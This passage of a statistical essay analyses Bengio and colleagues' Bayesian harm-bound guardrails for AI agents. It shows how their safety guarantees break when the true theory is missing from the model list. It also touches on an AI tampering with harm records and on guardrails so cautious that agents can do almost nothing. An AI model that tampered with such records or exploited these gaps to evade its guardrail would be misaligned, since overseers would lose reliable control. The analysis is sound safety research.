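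The proof follows W, defined as 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. W is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. The pump shows why. Let A be true, with equal priors, so that W starts at 2. After a warning, A's posterior is 0.2/0.7 and W is 3.5. After a quiet run, A's posterior is 0.8/1.3 and W is 1.625. Since A is true, these happen with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected value of W is

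0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.625 = 2

exactly where it started. The general calculation runs the same way:

E[next W] ≤ Σ_z P*(z) × [Σⱼ P(j) Pⱼ(z)] / [P(τ*) P*(z)] = 1/P(τ*)

Here P*(z) is the truth's probability for the next observation z, given everything so far, and the sum runs over the values of z for which P*(z) > 0. P*(z) appears once because the truth generates the data, and once in the denominator because Bayes' rule uses the truth's likelihood to update its posterior. The two cancel, and the remaining terms sum to at most 1/P(τ*) because each theory's probabilities sum to 1.

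The cancellation relies on the true theory being on the list. If C generates the warnings but only A and B are on the list, W for theory A has an expected value of 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 1.625, or about 2.19, after one run. W then tends to rise, and the proof's guarantee doesn't apply to A or any other theory on the list.

The last step uses Jean Ville's 1939 inequality. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches W₀/δ is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling if it got there. For the pump, W has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 40, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.025.

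Because Ville's inequality covers all times at once, the guardrail can consult the posterior before every action without weakening its guarantee. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already used the same argument in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), for an agent that learns by imitating a demonstrator whose policy it does not know.

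### The credible theories and the worst forecast among them

The floor implies a bound on the probability of harm. Proposition 4.3 takes the largest product of posterior and harm probability over the class, as before, and divides it by δP(τ*), where P(τ*) is now the truth's prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result never falls below the true probability of harm. For the pump's log with A true, it gives about 0.01/0.025 = 0.4. That is valid but 40 times too high, and with more theories the bound easily exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative.

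The paper's main result limits the search to a set of credible theories. With theories ranked from most to least probable, the set includes each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is between 0 and 1. The set is always finite, even when the class is infinite, and it always includes the most probable theory.

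By Proposition 4.4, if α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in this set at all times. The total that a theory's posterior is compared with never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior above α is in the set. By Proposition 4.2, the truth's posterior stays above α. Proposition 4.5 then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. If the truth is in the set, this maximum is at least the true probability of harm. Both steps also require the truth to be in the class, because a theory outside the class has no posterior and can never enter the set.

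In the pump example, the bound depends heavily on which theories are on the list. With equal priors on A and B and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.025, so we use 0.02. After the log, B's posterior of 0.0044 is too small to keep it, so only A remains and the bound is 0.01. If we add C, with a prior of one third for each theory and α = 0.016, C gets a posterior of about 0.94 and A about 0.06. Both stay, B is dropped, and the bound is 0.6. If the light really follows C, the longer list gives the right answer, while the shorter one gives 0.01 with a nominal 95% guarantee.

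The same method applies to A and A′, the theories that no warning can distinguish. With a prior of 0.01 on A′, α must be below 0.0005. A′ then stays in the set, and the bound is 0.9.

Bengio and colleagues apply this to a worry about tampering. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the record is accurate, the data cannot distinguish the two theories, but a small enough α keeps both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data follow the second theory, so the proof no longer guarantees that the first stays in the set.

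### How small must α be?

The condition α < δP(τ*) depends on the prior probability of the true theory. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the designer needs a lower bound on the prior of every theory that might be, which is a stronger requirement than having the true theory in the class. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

A prior that favours short programs makes the required α far smaller. If each extra bit halves the prior and the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α must be below 4 × 10⁻³². A theory of the world that covers the consequences of an AI system's actions would surely need more than 100 bits. Bengio assumes that the correct hypothesis has "a reasonable and finite description length", but a guarantee with a stated δ requires a figure for that length.

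The guardrail could do without this figure by comparing each theory's posterior with its own prior instead of with a common α, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) do in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. They keep a theory as long as its prior divided by its posterior is below 1/δ. For the true theory, this ratio starts at 1 and is a martingale, so by Ville's inequality the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds for any positive prior on the true theory, however small.

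Their leading example is as close to M-closed as real problems get. An urn holds 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. The class contains every possible number of green balls, so it includes the truth, and the random order of drawing determines all the probabilities. In their run, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green. A bad prior widens the confidence sets but does not invalidate them. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) reviews a related method that dates back to Herbert Robbins in 1970. That method compares each parameter value with a running sequence of estimates and needs no prior, but it also assumes that the true value belongs to the family.

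The final step of the harm bound also works for Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's sets, since it only requires a set that contains the truth. The two rules almost coincide when priors are equal, but when they are unequal, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's rule never excludes a theory for having a low prior. Suppose A′ has a prior of one in a billion and A is true. The log of warnings never changes the ratio of A′ to A, so A′ stays in the set as long as A does, and the bound stays at 0.9. An infinite class will contain a theory like A′ for almost any action. The common α excludes such theories, which makes the guardrail usable, but it would also exclude one that happened to be true. A designer has to accept either a bound that low-prior theories can dominate or an assumption about how low the true theory's prior can be.

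### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. Theirs has 10 arms, each with ten features that the agent can see, and each feature is 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and actual rewards vary around that average with variance 1. The agent starts with equal probability on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists.

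If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This level is about the mean reward expected of the best arm, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The setup is meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent usually prefers arms with higher expected rewards, but before each step a guardrail removes any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a threshold C. If it removes all ten arms, the episode ends.

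The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for each setting:

| Guardrail | Probability of harm it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | the true one, which no real system would know | almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | the average over all theories | no deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
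| Proposition 3.3 | that of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | few deaths and little reward, like Proposition 4.5 with a small α |
| Proposition 4.5 | the highest among credible theories | depends strongly on α |

Even the cheating guardrail failed at C = 0.1, because a bound on the harm from single actions does not by itself make a long series of actions safe. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%.

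With α near 1, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. The added risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even at the larger thresholds, and the agent earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like plain averaging, sometimes doing worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both.

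In a further test of how loose the bound was, an agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes with no rejections or deaths. Proposition 4.5 guarantees that the estimate is at least the true probability of harm with a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(τ*), which here is 1 − 1,024α. For α above about 0.001, this bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The observed frequency was well above the guarantee at larger values of α.

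With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the probability of harm for actions whose true probability was 0.5. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions. Small values of α avoid this failure, but they leave the agent able to do almost nothing. In this experiment, the settings that left the agent useful had little or no proved guarantee.

All these results come from a problem that is M-closed by construction. The experimenters drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists the agent considers, with the same equal probabilities as the agent's prior, and the agent could calculate its posterior exactly. Averaging is calibrated under these conditions, which may be why the posterior predictive guardrail did so well compared with the more elaborate ones. The experiment did not test a hidden list or a kind of reward that was missing from the agent's class.

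### Open problems, and theories that explain only a part

Bengio and colleagues list six problems to solve before such bounds could protect anyone. The first is excessive caution, since however much data is collected, some simple theory may fit it and still predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest addressing this with a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Two more problems are computational: estimating the posterior over a large class, and finding the most alarming credible theory each time the system proposes an action. They would train neural networks to approximate both. Another problem is turning a safety rule written in ordinary language into a variable that can be assigned a probability.

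The fifth is approximation error, which can make the assumption of membership fail in practice. Bengio distinguishes a network that gives weight to a bad hypothesis, which only makes the guardrail more cautious, from one that misses a good hypothesis, which he considers the really serious danger. If the network gives the true theory almost no weight, the guardrail behaves as if that theory were outside the class, even when the class formally contains it. Sampling from the network will not reveal the gap, because the missing hypothesis hardly ever appears in the samples. He proposes searching more widely and making sure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that humans had also missed.

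The sixth problem is that a complete theory of the data is generally too large to compute with. Bengio would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the ones people use when they consider what could go wrong before a risky decision. An engineer worried about the new way of running the pump, for example, thinks about what the pressure will do to one seal without trying to explain everything in the log.

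His stated reason is efficiency, but success might also weaken the assumption that all the proofs depend on. The guardrail would no longer need a theory that is right about every observation, only a partial theory that is right about whatever makes this action dangerous. It is much easier to believe that the list contains a correct theory of the seal than a correct theory of the whole pump. The existing proofs do not extend to this case, because they use the probability each theory assigns to all the data, and a theory of the seal does not assign a probability to most of the log. A new proof would have to define how evidence counts for or against a partial theory, and it would still have to assume that the list contains a correct one.

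## M-complete: judging simple models by a fuller one

The harm bounds require the true theory to be on the list. The engineer with the slow simulation doesn't need it there, because she only wants a quick substitute for her simulation. Let C be that simulation, so that she believes the light comes on in 30% of runs and the new action causes harm with probability 0.6. She can run C on a few test actions, but it is too slow to run on every proposed action, so she must rely on A or B for the rest.

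### Expected utility under the belief model

Vehtari and Ojanen describe the choice of a substitute as two decisions. Each candidate Mₖ first determines an action âₖ, the one that would have the highest expected utility if Mₖ's forecasts were right. The analyst then values that action under the belief model M*, by the same formula as for a forecast's expected score:

ū(Mₖ) = ∫ u(âₖ, ỹ) p(ỹ | D, M*) dỹ

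Here u(a, ỹ) is the utility of taking action a when the outcome is ỹ. The analyst keeps the candidate with the highest ū. The action may be practical, such as allowing or blocking a run, or it may be announcing a forecast. Under the log score, the best candidate is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the belief model's forecast. Under squared error, the best candidate is the one whose mean forecast is closest to the belief model's mean, and the rest of the distribution does not matter.

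This formula does not use the candidates' posterior probabilities. Vehtari and Ojanen show that these probabilities would be the right criterion if the list were exhaustive and the utility were 1 for picking the true model and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of picking Mₖ would then be exactly p(Mₖ | D). The engineer believes neither A nor B, so under that utility both are worth zero to her and she cannot rank them. The odds of 224 to 1 therefore play no part in her calculation. The log matters only because she uses it to fit and check C.

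### A forecasts the light better, but B gives the better decision

Suppose first that the engineer wants to forecast the warning light. Under C, A's expected log score is 0.3 × log 0.2 + 0.7 × log 0.8 = −0.639 per run and B's is −0.693, so A is the better substitute.

Suppose she has to decide whether to allow the new action. Allowing it is worth 1, minus 50 if it causes harm, and blocking it is worth 0. If h is the probability of harm, allowing has an expected value of 1 − 50h, which is +0.5 under A, −14 under B and −29 under C. She would therefore allow the action if she relied on A but block it if she relied on B.

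| Substitute | Expected log score for the light, under C | Resulting decision | Value of that decision, under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.639 | allow | −29 |
| B | −0.693 | block | 0 |

B is the much better substitute for this decision, even though its harm figure is only half of C's. The decision depends only on whether that figure is above or below 0.02, where 1 − 50h changes sign.

B would lead to the wrong decision for some sizes of loss. Under C, the engineer should block the action when the loss from harm exceeds about 1.7. Under B she blocks it only above 3.3, and under A only above 100. If she relies on B, she wrongly allows the action when the loss from harm is between 1.7 and 3.3, which adds at most 1 to her expected loss under C. If she relies on A, she wrongly allows it between 1.7 and 100, which can add up to 59.

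Part of the problem is that the log score in the table rates predictions of the light, not of the harm. Scoring the two theories on harm would favour B, with −0.87 against −2.77. But scoring the right variable is not always enough. Suppose a belief model puts the probability of harm at 0.03, and two substitutes put it at 0.015 and 0.1. The first substitute has the smaller KL divergence from the belief model, 0.006 against 0.037, yet it leads the engineer to allow an action with an expected value of −0.5.

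The utility should therefore be that of the decision at hand, as Vehtari and Ojanen recommend. They mention a health policy study whose utility combined the accuracy of predicted death rates with the money spent on collecting the data. They add that analysts often have no explicit costs and use a general-purpose score instead.

Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, makes this idea precise. An approximation is adequate for a decision, at tolerance ε, if the action it leads to is at most ε worse than the best action under the target distribution. B is adequate at a tolerance of zero, and A only at 29 or more. Plummer also measures how far a forecast must move, in KL divergence, before the decision changes. Raising A's harm figure from 0.01 to the threshold of 0.02 is a move of only 0.004, compared with 0.276 for lowering B's from 0.3 to 0.02. A correction that barely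 changes A's log score could therefore reverse the decision.

An analyst who can compute the exact posterior can choose the utility function afterwards, since the same posterior can be used for every decision. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) points out that separating these steps is no longer optimal when the posterior is approximate. Methods like the one in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) therefore include the expected utility when fitting the approximation.

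### Projection predictive inference

A and B have no parameters to set. If a candidate had parameters, the engineer could fit them to the log in the usual way and then value the result under C. Projection predictive inference instead sets them so that the candidate's forecasts imitate those of the belief model, which this literature usually calls the reference model. Dennis Lindley introduced the approach for linear regression in 1968. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it by predicting body fat from 13 measurements of each of 251 people. Some of the measurements have to be taken with a tape measure, so a model that needs fewer of them saves work.

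The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a reference model that uses all the variables, and check it. McLatchie and colleagues ask for a model that the analyst would be happy to use as it is.
2. Draw parameter values θ* from the reference model's posterior. For each draw, find the parameter value of the smaller model whose forecasts come closest, on average over the n observed inputs xᵢ:

   θ⊥ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ KL( p(ỹ | xᵢ, θ*, M*) ‖ p(ỹ | xᵢ, θ, Mₖ) )

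3. Average the remaining divergence over the draws. This is the loss from using the smaller model in place of the reference model.
4. Search for a good set of variables. In forward search, which *Projection Predictive Inference for Generalized Linear and Additive Multilevel Models* (2020) uses, the analyst starts with none and at each step adds the variable that reduces the loss most.
5. Stop when the loss is acceptable.

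Suppose C predicts the light from temperature, with warnings in 20% of cold runs and 40% of hot ones, and half of all runs are hot. A smaller model that ignores temperature has a single warning rate, which projects to 30%, and the loss is 0.024 per run. The engineer can compare that loss with the cost of installing a thermometer.

In linear regression with normally distributed noise, the projected noise variance is the reference model's noise variance plus the average squared difference between the two models' fitted values. The smaller model's forecasts therefore become wider to allow for the variables it omits. If the reference model's noise variance is 1 and the average squared difference is 0.2, the smaller model has a noise variance of 1.2 and the loss is ½ log 1.2, or about 0.09.

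The smaller model needs no prior of its own, because its parameters are projected from the reference model's posterior. Vehtari and Ojanen stress that the projected distribution does not approximate the posterior the smaller model would have had by itself. The projected distribution can contain information from variables that the smaller model lacks.

Deciding when to stop is harder. An early rule kept the smallest model that achieved, say, 90% of the possible reduction in loss relative to a model with no variables. Piironen and Vehtari consider this unreliable because it measures closeness to the reference model. A smaller model can differ from the reference model and still be just as close to the truth, so the difference may not reduce its real predictive accuracy. They recommend repeating the whole search with part of the data held out, then choosing the smallest model that is at least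 95% likely to score no more than a chosen margin below the reference model on the held-out data. They suggest a margin of 5% of the gap between the reference model's score and that of a model with no variables.

### How well projection works

Piironen and Vehtari compared projection with nine other ways of selecting variables. In their simulations, the outcome depended on 15 of 100 variables. They generated 50 data sets for each combination of three sample sizes (100, 200 and 400 observations) and three levels of correlation between variables, and tested every selected model on 1,000 new observations. The reference model was a Bayesian average over the possible sets of variables.

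One of the rival methods was ten-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the data into ten parts, fits each model to nine of them, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test. With 100 observations, cross-validation and five other criteria selected models that predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, and sometimes worse. They did reasonably well only with 400 observations. Projection predicted almost as well as the reference model even with 100 observations, using about 10 to 15 variables, and its results varied much less from one data set to the next. On average, no method selected a model that predicted better than the reference model.

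Cross-validation failed because the search overfitted. A single model's cross-validated score is a nearly unbiased but noisy estimate of its predictive accuracy. Choosing the highest of many scores therefore tends to select models whose scores are too high by chance. If 100 equally good models had scores with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the top score would overstate its model's quality by about 2.5. In the simulations, the selected models' cross-validated scores were far above their scores on new data, and some of this gap remained at 400 observations. Cross-validation is safe for choosing only the number of variables, because it then compares far fewer models.

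Ranking variables by their posterior probability of belonging in the model identified the 15 relevant variables slightly better than projection did. Projection's predictive advantage came largely from how it set the parameters, since projecting the parameters also improved predictions when another method had ranked the variables. *Using reference models in variable selection* (2020) found that several common selection methods also became more accurate and more stable when a reference model first filtered the noise out of the observed outcomes.

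Piironen and Vehtari also used five real data sets, ranging from 54 ovarian cancer samples with 1,536 variables to 1,992 crime records with 102 variables. The reference model again predicted better than any selected model. Projection was the most consistent way to simplify it, although selecting the five or so most probable variables worked better for the ovarian data.

These results show that a good belief model is worth imitating, but the experiments did not include a bad one. In the simulations, the true process was a linear regression on one of the sets of variables that the reference model averaged over, so the reference model's own class was M-closed. With the real data, there was no guarantee that the class contained the truth, but the reference model happened to predict well there too.

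### When the process is too complex for the sample

In other M-complete problems, the analyst thinks a true process exists but cannot write down even a slow model of it, and so has to weight the candidates by the data. Clarke and colleagues simulated this situation with seven classes of random function, including smooth waves, step functions and "Doppler" functions, which oscillate faster and faster towards one end. In their main runs, each predictor had 100 noisy observations and 29 nested models, each with one more term than the last. They repeated every setting thousands of times.

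For two of their five predictors, Clarke and colleagues recorded which model supplied each forecast. When the list of models suited the function, the choices clustered somewhere in the middle, where adding a term would have increased random error more than it improved the fit. In harder cases, the predictors defaulted to either the simplest model, which Clarke and colleagues call "bailing out", or the most complex, which they call "bailing in".

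With the Doppler functions, the smallest models consistently received about 85% of the posterior probability, although the true functions were nothing like them. The oscillations were too fast for 100 observations to reveal, and the predictors in effect forecast zero. This was hard to detect from the forecast errors, because a Doppler function is never more than 0.5 from zero and ignoring it added little error. The errors averaged between 0.79 and 0.85, and the noise alone would have caused an average error of about 0.80.

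With functions made of narrow bumps and 100 observations, the predictors used the simplest model. Clarke and colleagues then raised the sample to 350 and cut the noise to a tenth. After that change, the predictors used the most complex model on the list with two of the three sets of terms, but still used the simplest with the third.

The same thing happened with real data. In records of 517 forest fires, the two predictors settled on models with two to four of the 77 possible terms before half the records had been used. The predictions were relatively poor, and a cluster analysis suggested that the records mixed two or more populations. An analyst who looked only at the posterior would have missed these problems, because it concentrated on one small model, as it would if that model were true.

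Clarke and colleagues treat both kinds of default as a sign that the list is wrong. In data on the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, the two predictors bailed in when the list used polynomial terms, and their average error was about 64. Switching to a list of sine and cosine terms reduced the error to about 16. But finding a better list takes data, and a small sample may not be enough.

Piironen and Vehtari used a Bayesian average as the reference model, and nothing beat it. But Clarke and colleagues found that averaging often did much worse than taking a weighted median of the models' forecasts. For functions generated by small neural networks, with sine and cosine terms, the average error was 8.6 for averaging and 0.94 for the median. They think a few extreme forecasts can distort an average too easily. An average over a list of models that doesn't include the true one may therefore be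 a poor reference model.

### Errors in the belief model

Every result in this framing is relative to the belief model. Suppose the engineer has modelled one seal wrongly, so that her simulation gives the right warning rate but puts the probability of harm at 0.005 when it is really 0.6. Under the faulty simulation, allowing the action is worth 1 − 50 × 0.005 = +0.75. A also allows the action and appears to lose nothing, whereas B blocks it and appears to lose 0.75. The engineer compares the substitutes correctly and chooses A, but the true expected value of her decision is 1 − 50 × 0.6 = −29. A neural network trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian posterior would likewise reproduce that posterior's errors.

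The comparison also cannot show that a candidate is better than the belief model. Because the log score is proper, the belief model always has the best expected score when its own forecasts are used to calculate that score. Even if the light really followed A, the engineer would calculate that A was worse than C by 0.028 per run.

The usual reply is to check the belief model against data before relying on it. McLatchie and colleagues recommend varying the prior and the likelihood to see how much the posterior depends on them, simulating data from the fitted model to see whether they resemble the real data, and using cross-validation to see how well the model forecasts observations it was not fitted to. They warn that the simulation check tends to be too optimistic because it uses the same data for fitting and testing. Piironen and Vehtari also stress criticising the reference model, since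 nobody has an automatic way to build a good one.

Such checks can catch many errors. Under C, the expected number of warnings in 100 runs is 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, and the log has 30. That count would be 2.5 standard deviations too high under A and 4 standard deviations too low under B. If the engineer had believed either A or B, the log would have given her reason to doubt it.

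But the faulty simulation passes the same checks as C, because the two differ only on harm, as A and A′ did. The checks can also miss rare events, because something that happens in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. And they cover only the conditions in which the data were collected, while the proposed action would run the pump in a new way.

To test the harm figure itself, the engineer needs evidence about harm, such as trials of the seals at the new pressure. Without such evidence, she can still work out how wrong the figure would have to be to change her decision. If she believes C, blocking is right unless 0.6 is more than 30 times too high. If she believes the faulty simulation, allowing is right only if 0.005 is less than four times too low.

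## M-open: what the posterior does when every model is false

The engineer could use a simulation to judge A and B. The inspector has only the log, and he is sure that neither theory is true. Bayes' rule still gives him odds of 224 to 1 in favor of A. Suppose the light actually follows a third theory, C, which the inspector has never thought of and under which the new action causes harm with probability 0.6.

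### Belief moves to the nearest model

Under C, warnings arrive in 30% of runs. Each one multiplies the odds on A by 0.4 and each quiet run by 1.6, so the logarithm of the odds changes on average by

0.3 × log 0.4 + 0.7 × log 1.6 = 0.054

per run. This is the difference between two KL divergences, 0.082 from C to B and 0.028 from C to A. A forecasts the light worse than C would, but it loses less per run than B does, so the odds on A grow without limit. For independent data and any finite list, the same argument shows that belief moves to whichever model has the smallest KL divergence from the true process.

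Berk (1966) gave an early general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior for a parameter ends up inside a set of values that Berk calls the "asymptotic carrier". This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior may then never converge.

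Bengio and colleagues construct a simple case of this. Applied to the pump, it has one theory that predicts warnings in 40% of runs and another that predicts them in 60%, while the true rate is 50%. The two theories are equally far from the truth, so the log odds wander with no tendency in either direction. After 10,000 runs, the numbers of warnings and quiet runs typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one theory or the other. The odds will almost surely keep swinging between opposite extremes forever. At most moments, an analyst would find nearly all the posterior probability on one false theory.

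Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates around the nearest model even in classes with infinitely many parameters. Their theorem assumes independent observations from a single distribution. The prior must put enough weight on models almost as near to the truth as the nearest one, and the class must not be too complex. These two main conditions resemble Schwartz's conditions for finding a true model. The nearest model's divergence must also be finite, which fails if every model in the class gives probability zero to something that can happen.

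Settling on a false model can be harmless if the analyst doesn't need the part that is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analyst who fits a flexible curve and assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors have some other distribution.

In other cases the nearest model is wrong about what the analyst wants to know. Econometricians call the nearest parameter value "pseudo-true", and *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) points out that guarantees about this value do not establish how it relates to the quantity of economic interest. The paper quotes White's 1982 warning that an estimator with a well-defined limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

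The pump is an example. A's warning rate is closer to C's, but B's probability of harm is closer. Only the light affects the posterior, and a small change in its true rate would reverse the result. If that rate were above 33.9%, the posterior would concentrate on B, and the estimated probability of harm would settle at 0.3 instead of 0.01, although the true probability could be 0.6 in both cases.

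### More data, more confidence

The table shows the inspector's estimate as the log grows, assuming he starts with equal priors and exactly 30% of the runs have warnings.

| Runs | Odds on A against B | Averaged probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.155 |
| 50 | 15 to 1 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 224 to 1 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²³ to 1 | 0.010 |

The true probability is 0.6, so his estimate was most accurate before he had logged any runs, and each run he logged made him more confident and less accurate.

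A model with a free parameter can have a further problem, which concerns the width of its intervals. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that in large samples the posterior is close to a normal distribution and its intervals have their stated coverage. In repeated samples, about 95% of the 95% intervals then contain the true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the model is wrong. The posterior is still close to normal, and it is centred on a good estimate of the nearest value, but its width is generally wrong. For one parameter and n observations,

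posterior variance ≈ 1/(nV)

variance of the estimate ≈ S/(nV²)

V measures how sharply the KL divergence rises on either side of the nearest value, and S measures how much the slope of the log probability at that value varies between observations. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because S then equals V, but they can differ by any factor when the model is wrong.

Their example is a normal model with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, fitted to data whose variance is σ². V is then 1 and S is σ². The 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but it would have to extend 1.96σ/√n to contain the true mean in 95% of samples. If σ is 2, the interval contains the mean in only 67% of samples, and if σ is 10, in 16%. If σ is 0.5, it contains the mean more than 99.9% of the time. The sample size cancels out of the ratio of the two widths, so collecting more data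 does not correct the coverage.

Dependence between observations can cause the same problem. Suppose the light comes on in 65% of runs that follow a warning and in 15% of the others. The overall rate is still 30%. If an analyst assumes the runs are independent, the estimate will still converge to that rate, but the variance of the observed rate will be three times what the model implies. In long logs, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 74% of the time.

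In both examples the nearest value is still the real mean or the real warning rate. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, illustrate a case where this fails. They fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 noisy observations generated from a sine curve. As the sample grew, the 95% band tightened around a line that cannot follow the curve. They add that poor coverage and lopsided errors can reveal the problem in practice, when the true curve is unknown.

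Jewson reviews tempered and generalized posteriors, many of which give the data less weight to avoid overconfidence. This reweighting could slow the inspector's move towards A, but it could not bring his estimate near 0.6, because every average of A and B lies between 0.01 and 0.3.

### Does the harm bound survive?

Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result adapts to a list of theories that omits the true one. The theories nearest to the truth in KL divergence take its place, and their combined posterior probability goes to 1. This does not by itself show that the harm bound adapts too.

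When every theory is false, the bound does not carry over to the true probability of harm. Suppose one theory, τ°, is nearer to the truth than all the others, and enough independent data have arrived to make it the most probable. The one-line proof for independent data still holds with τ° in place of the true theory, and gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ°), where h is again the probability of harm and τ̃ is the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. So h(τ̃) is an upper bound on the probability of harm that the *nearest theory* predicts. For the pump, the nearest theory is A, and both its prediction and the bound are 0.01, while the true probability is 60 times as high.

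With α at 0.02, the bound from credible theories was also 0.01 after 100 runs. Lowering α to 0.004 brings B into the set and raises the bound to 0.3, which is still half the true probability. After 1,000 runs, α would have to be about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ to keep B in the set. No choice of α can raise the bound above 0.3, because no theory on the list gives harm a higher probability.

### A weaker guarantee

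A weaker result still holds when the truth is outside the model class. It follows from the steps in Bengio and colleagues' proof, but it is not a published theorem.

Let P* be the true process, and let j be a theory on the list that meets two conditions:

- For every possible log D of any length, Pⱼ(D) ≥ c P*(D), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
- For every action the guardrail considers, j predicts at least as much harm as the true process does.

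Let P(j) be the prior probability of theory j. If α < cδP(j), then with probability at least 1 − δ, theory j stays in the credible set at all times, so the highest probability of harm assigned by any theory in the set is never below the true probability.

To see why, write m(D) for the average probability that the listed theories give to the log, weighted by their priors. Bayes' rule and the first condition give

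P(j | D) = P(j) Pⱼ(D) / m(D) ≥ c P(j) × P*(D) / m(D)

So j's posterior can become very small only if the ratio R = m(D)/P*(D) becomes very large. R starts at 1, and its expected next value is never higher than its present value, even though the true process is not on the list. For the pump with equal priors on A and B, the averaged forecast of a warning on the first run is 35% and the true probability is 30%. The expected value of R after one run is

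0.3 × (0.35/0.30) + 0.7 × (0.65/0.70) = 1

By Ville's inequality, the probability that R ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If R never reaches 1/δ, j's posterior stays above cδP(j), and therefore above α, so j remains in the set. When j is the true theory, c equals 1 and this reduces to the original result.

The original proof followed the posterior probability of the truth, which has no meaning if the truth is not on the list. Here we compare the whole list with the truth and then consider how far j can fall behind. The quantity −log c is the most that j may ever trail the true process in total log score.

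A theory can meet that condition if its errors eventually stop. Suppose theory E agrees with C about the harm and the 30% warning rate, except that it gives the light a 20% chance of coming on in each of the first ten runs. The worst case for E is ten warnings in a row, which has (0.2/0.3)¹⁰ = 0.017 times the probability under E that it has under C, so c is 0.017. With a prior of 0.1 on E and δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds if α is below 0.000086, however long the log becomes.

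If E gives the 20% figure in every run, it loses an average of 0.028 in log score per run, and the losses add up. In a typical log, the probability E gives to the data falls to about 6% of the true probability after 100 runs, and to about 6 × 10⁻¹³ of it after 1,000. No positive c therefore works for logs of every length. A designer could limit the guarantee to a fixed number of runs, but for 1,000 runs α would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ even for a typical log. Almost any theory with a tolerable record would then be credible, and the guardrail would block nearly everything.

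This restriction is severe because a theory of a complicated world will usually be slightly wrong all the time. It is not enough for the list to contain a theory that is cautious about harm and approximately right about everything else.

A guardrail may still be safe when this guarantee fails, because j's rivals on the list are also wrong. Suppose the list also contains a theory with A's warning rate and a harm figure of 0.7. It can never be distinguished from A using the log, so with a small enough α it stays in the set and the bound is 0.7, which is safely above 0.6. If the same theory had B's warning rate instead, its posterior after 1,000 runs would be so small that the guardrail would drop it at any practical α. Its harm figure is the same in both cases, but whether it stays in the set depends on how well it forecasts a warning light.

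### What do odds of 224 to 1 mean when both theories are false?

The harm estimates above treat posterior probabilities as weights. There is a separate dispute about whether those weights are probabilities of anything. Bernardo and Smith refused to assign probabilities to models outside the M-closed view, because a model known to be false must have probability 0.

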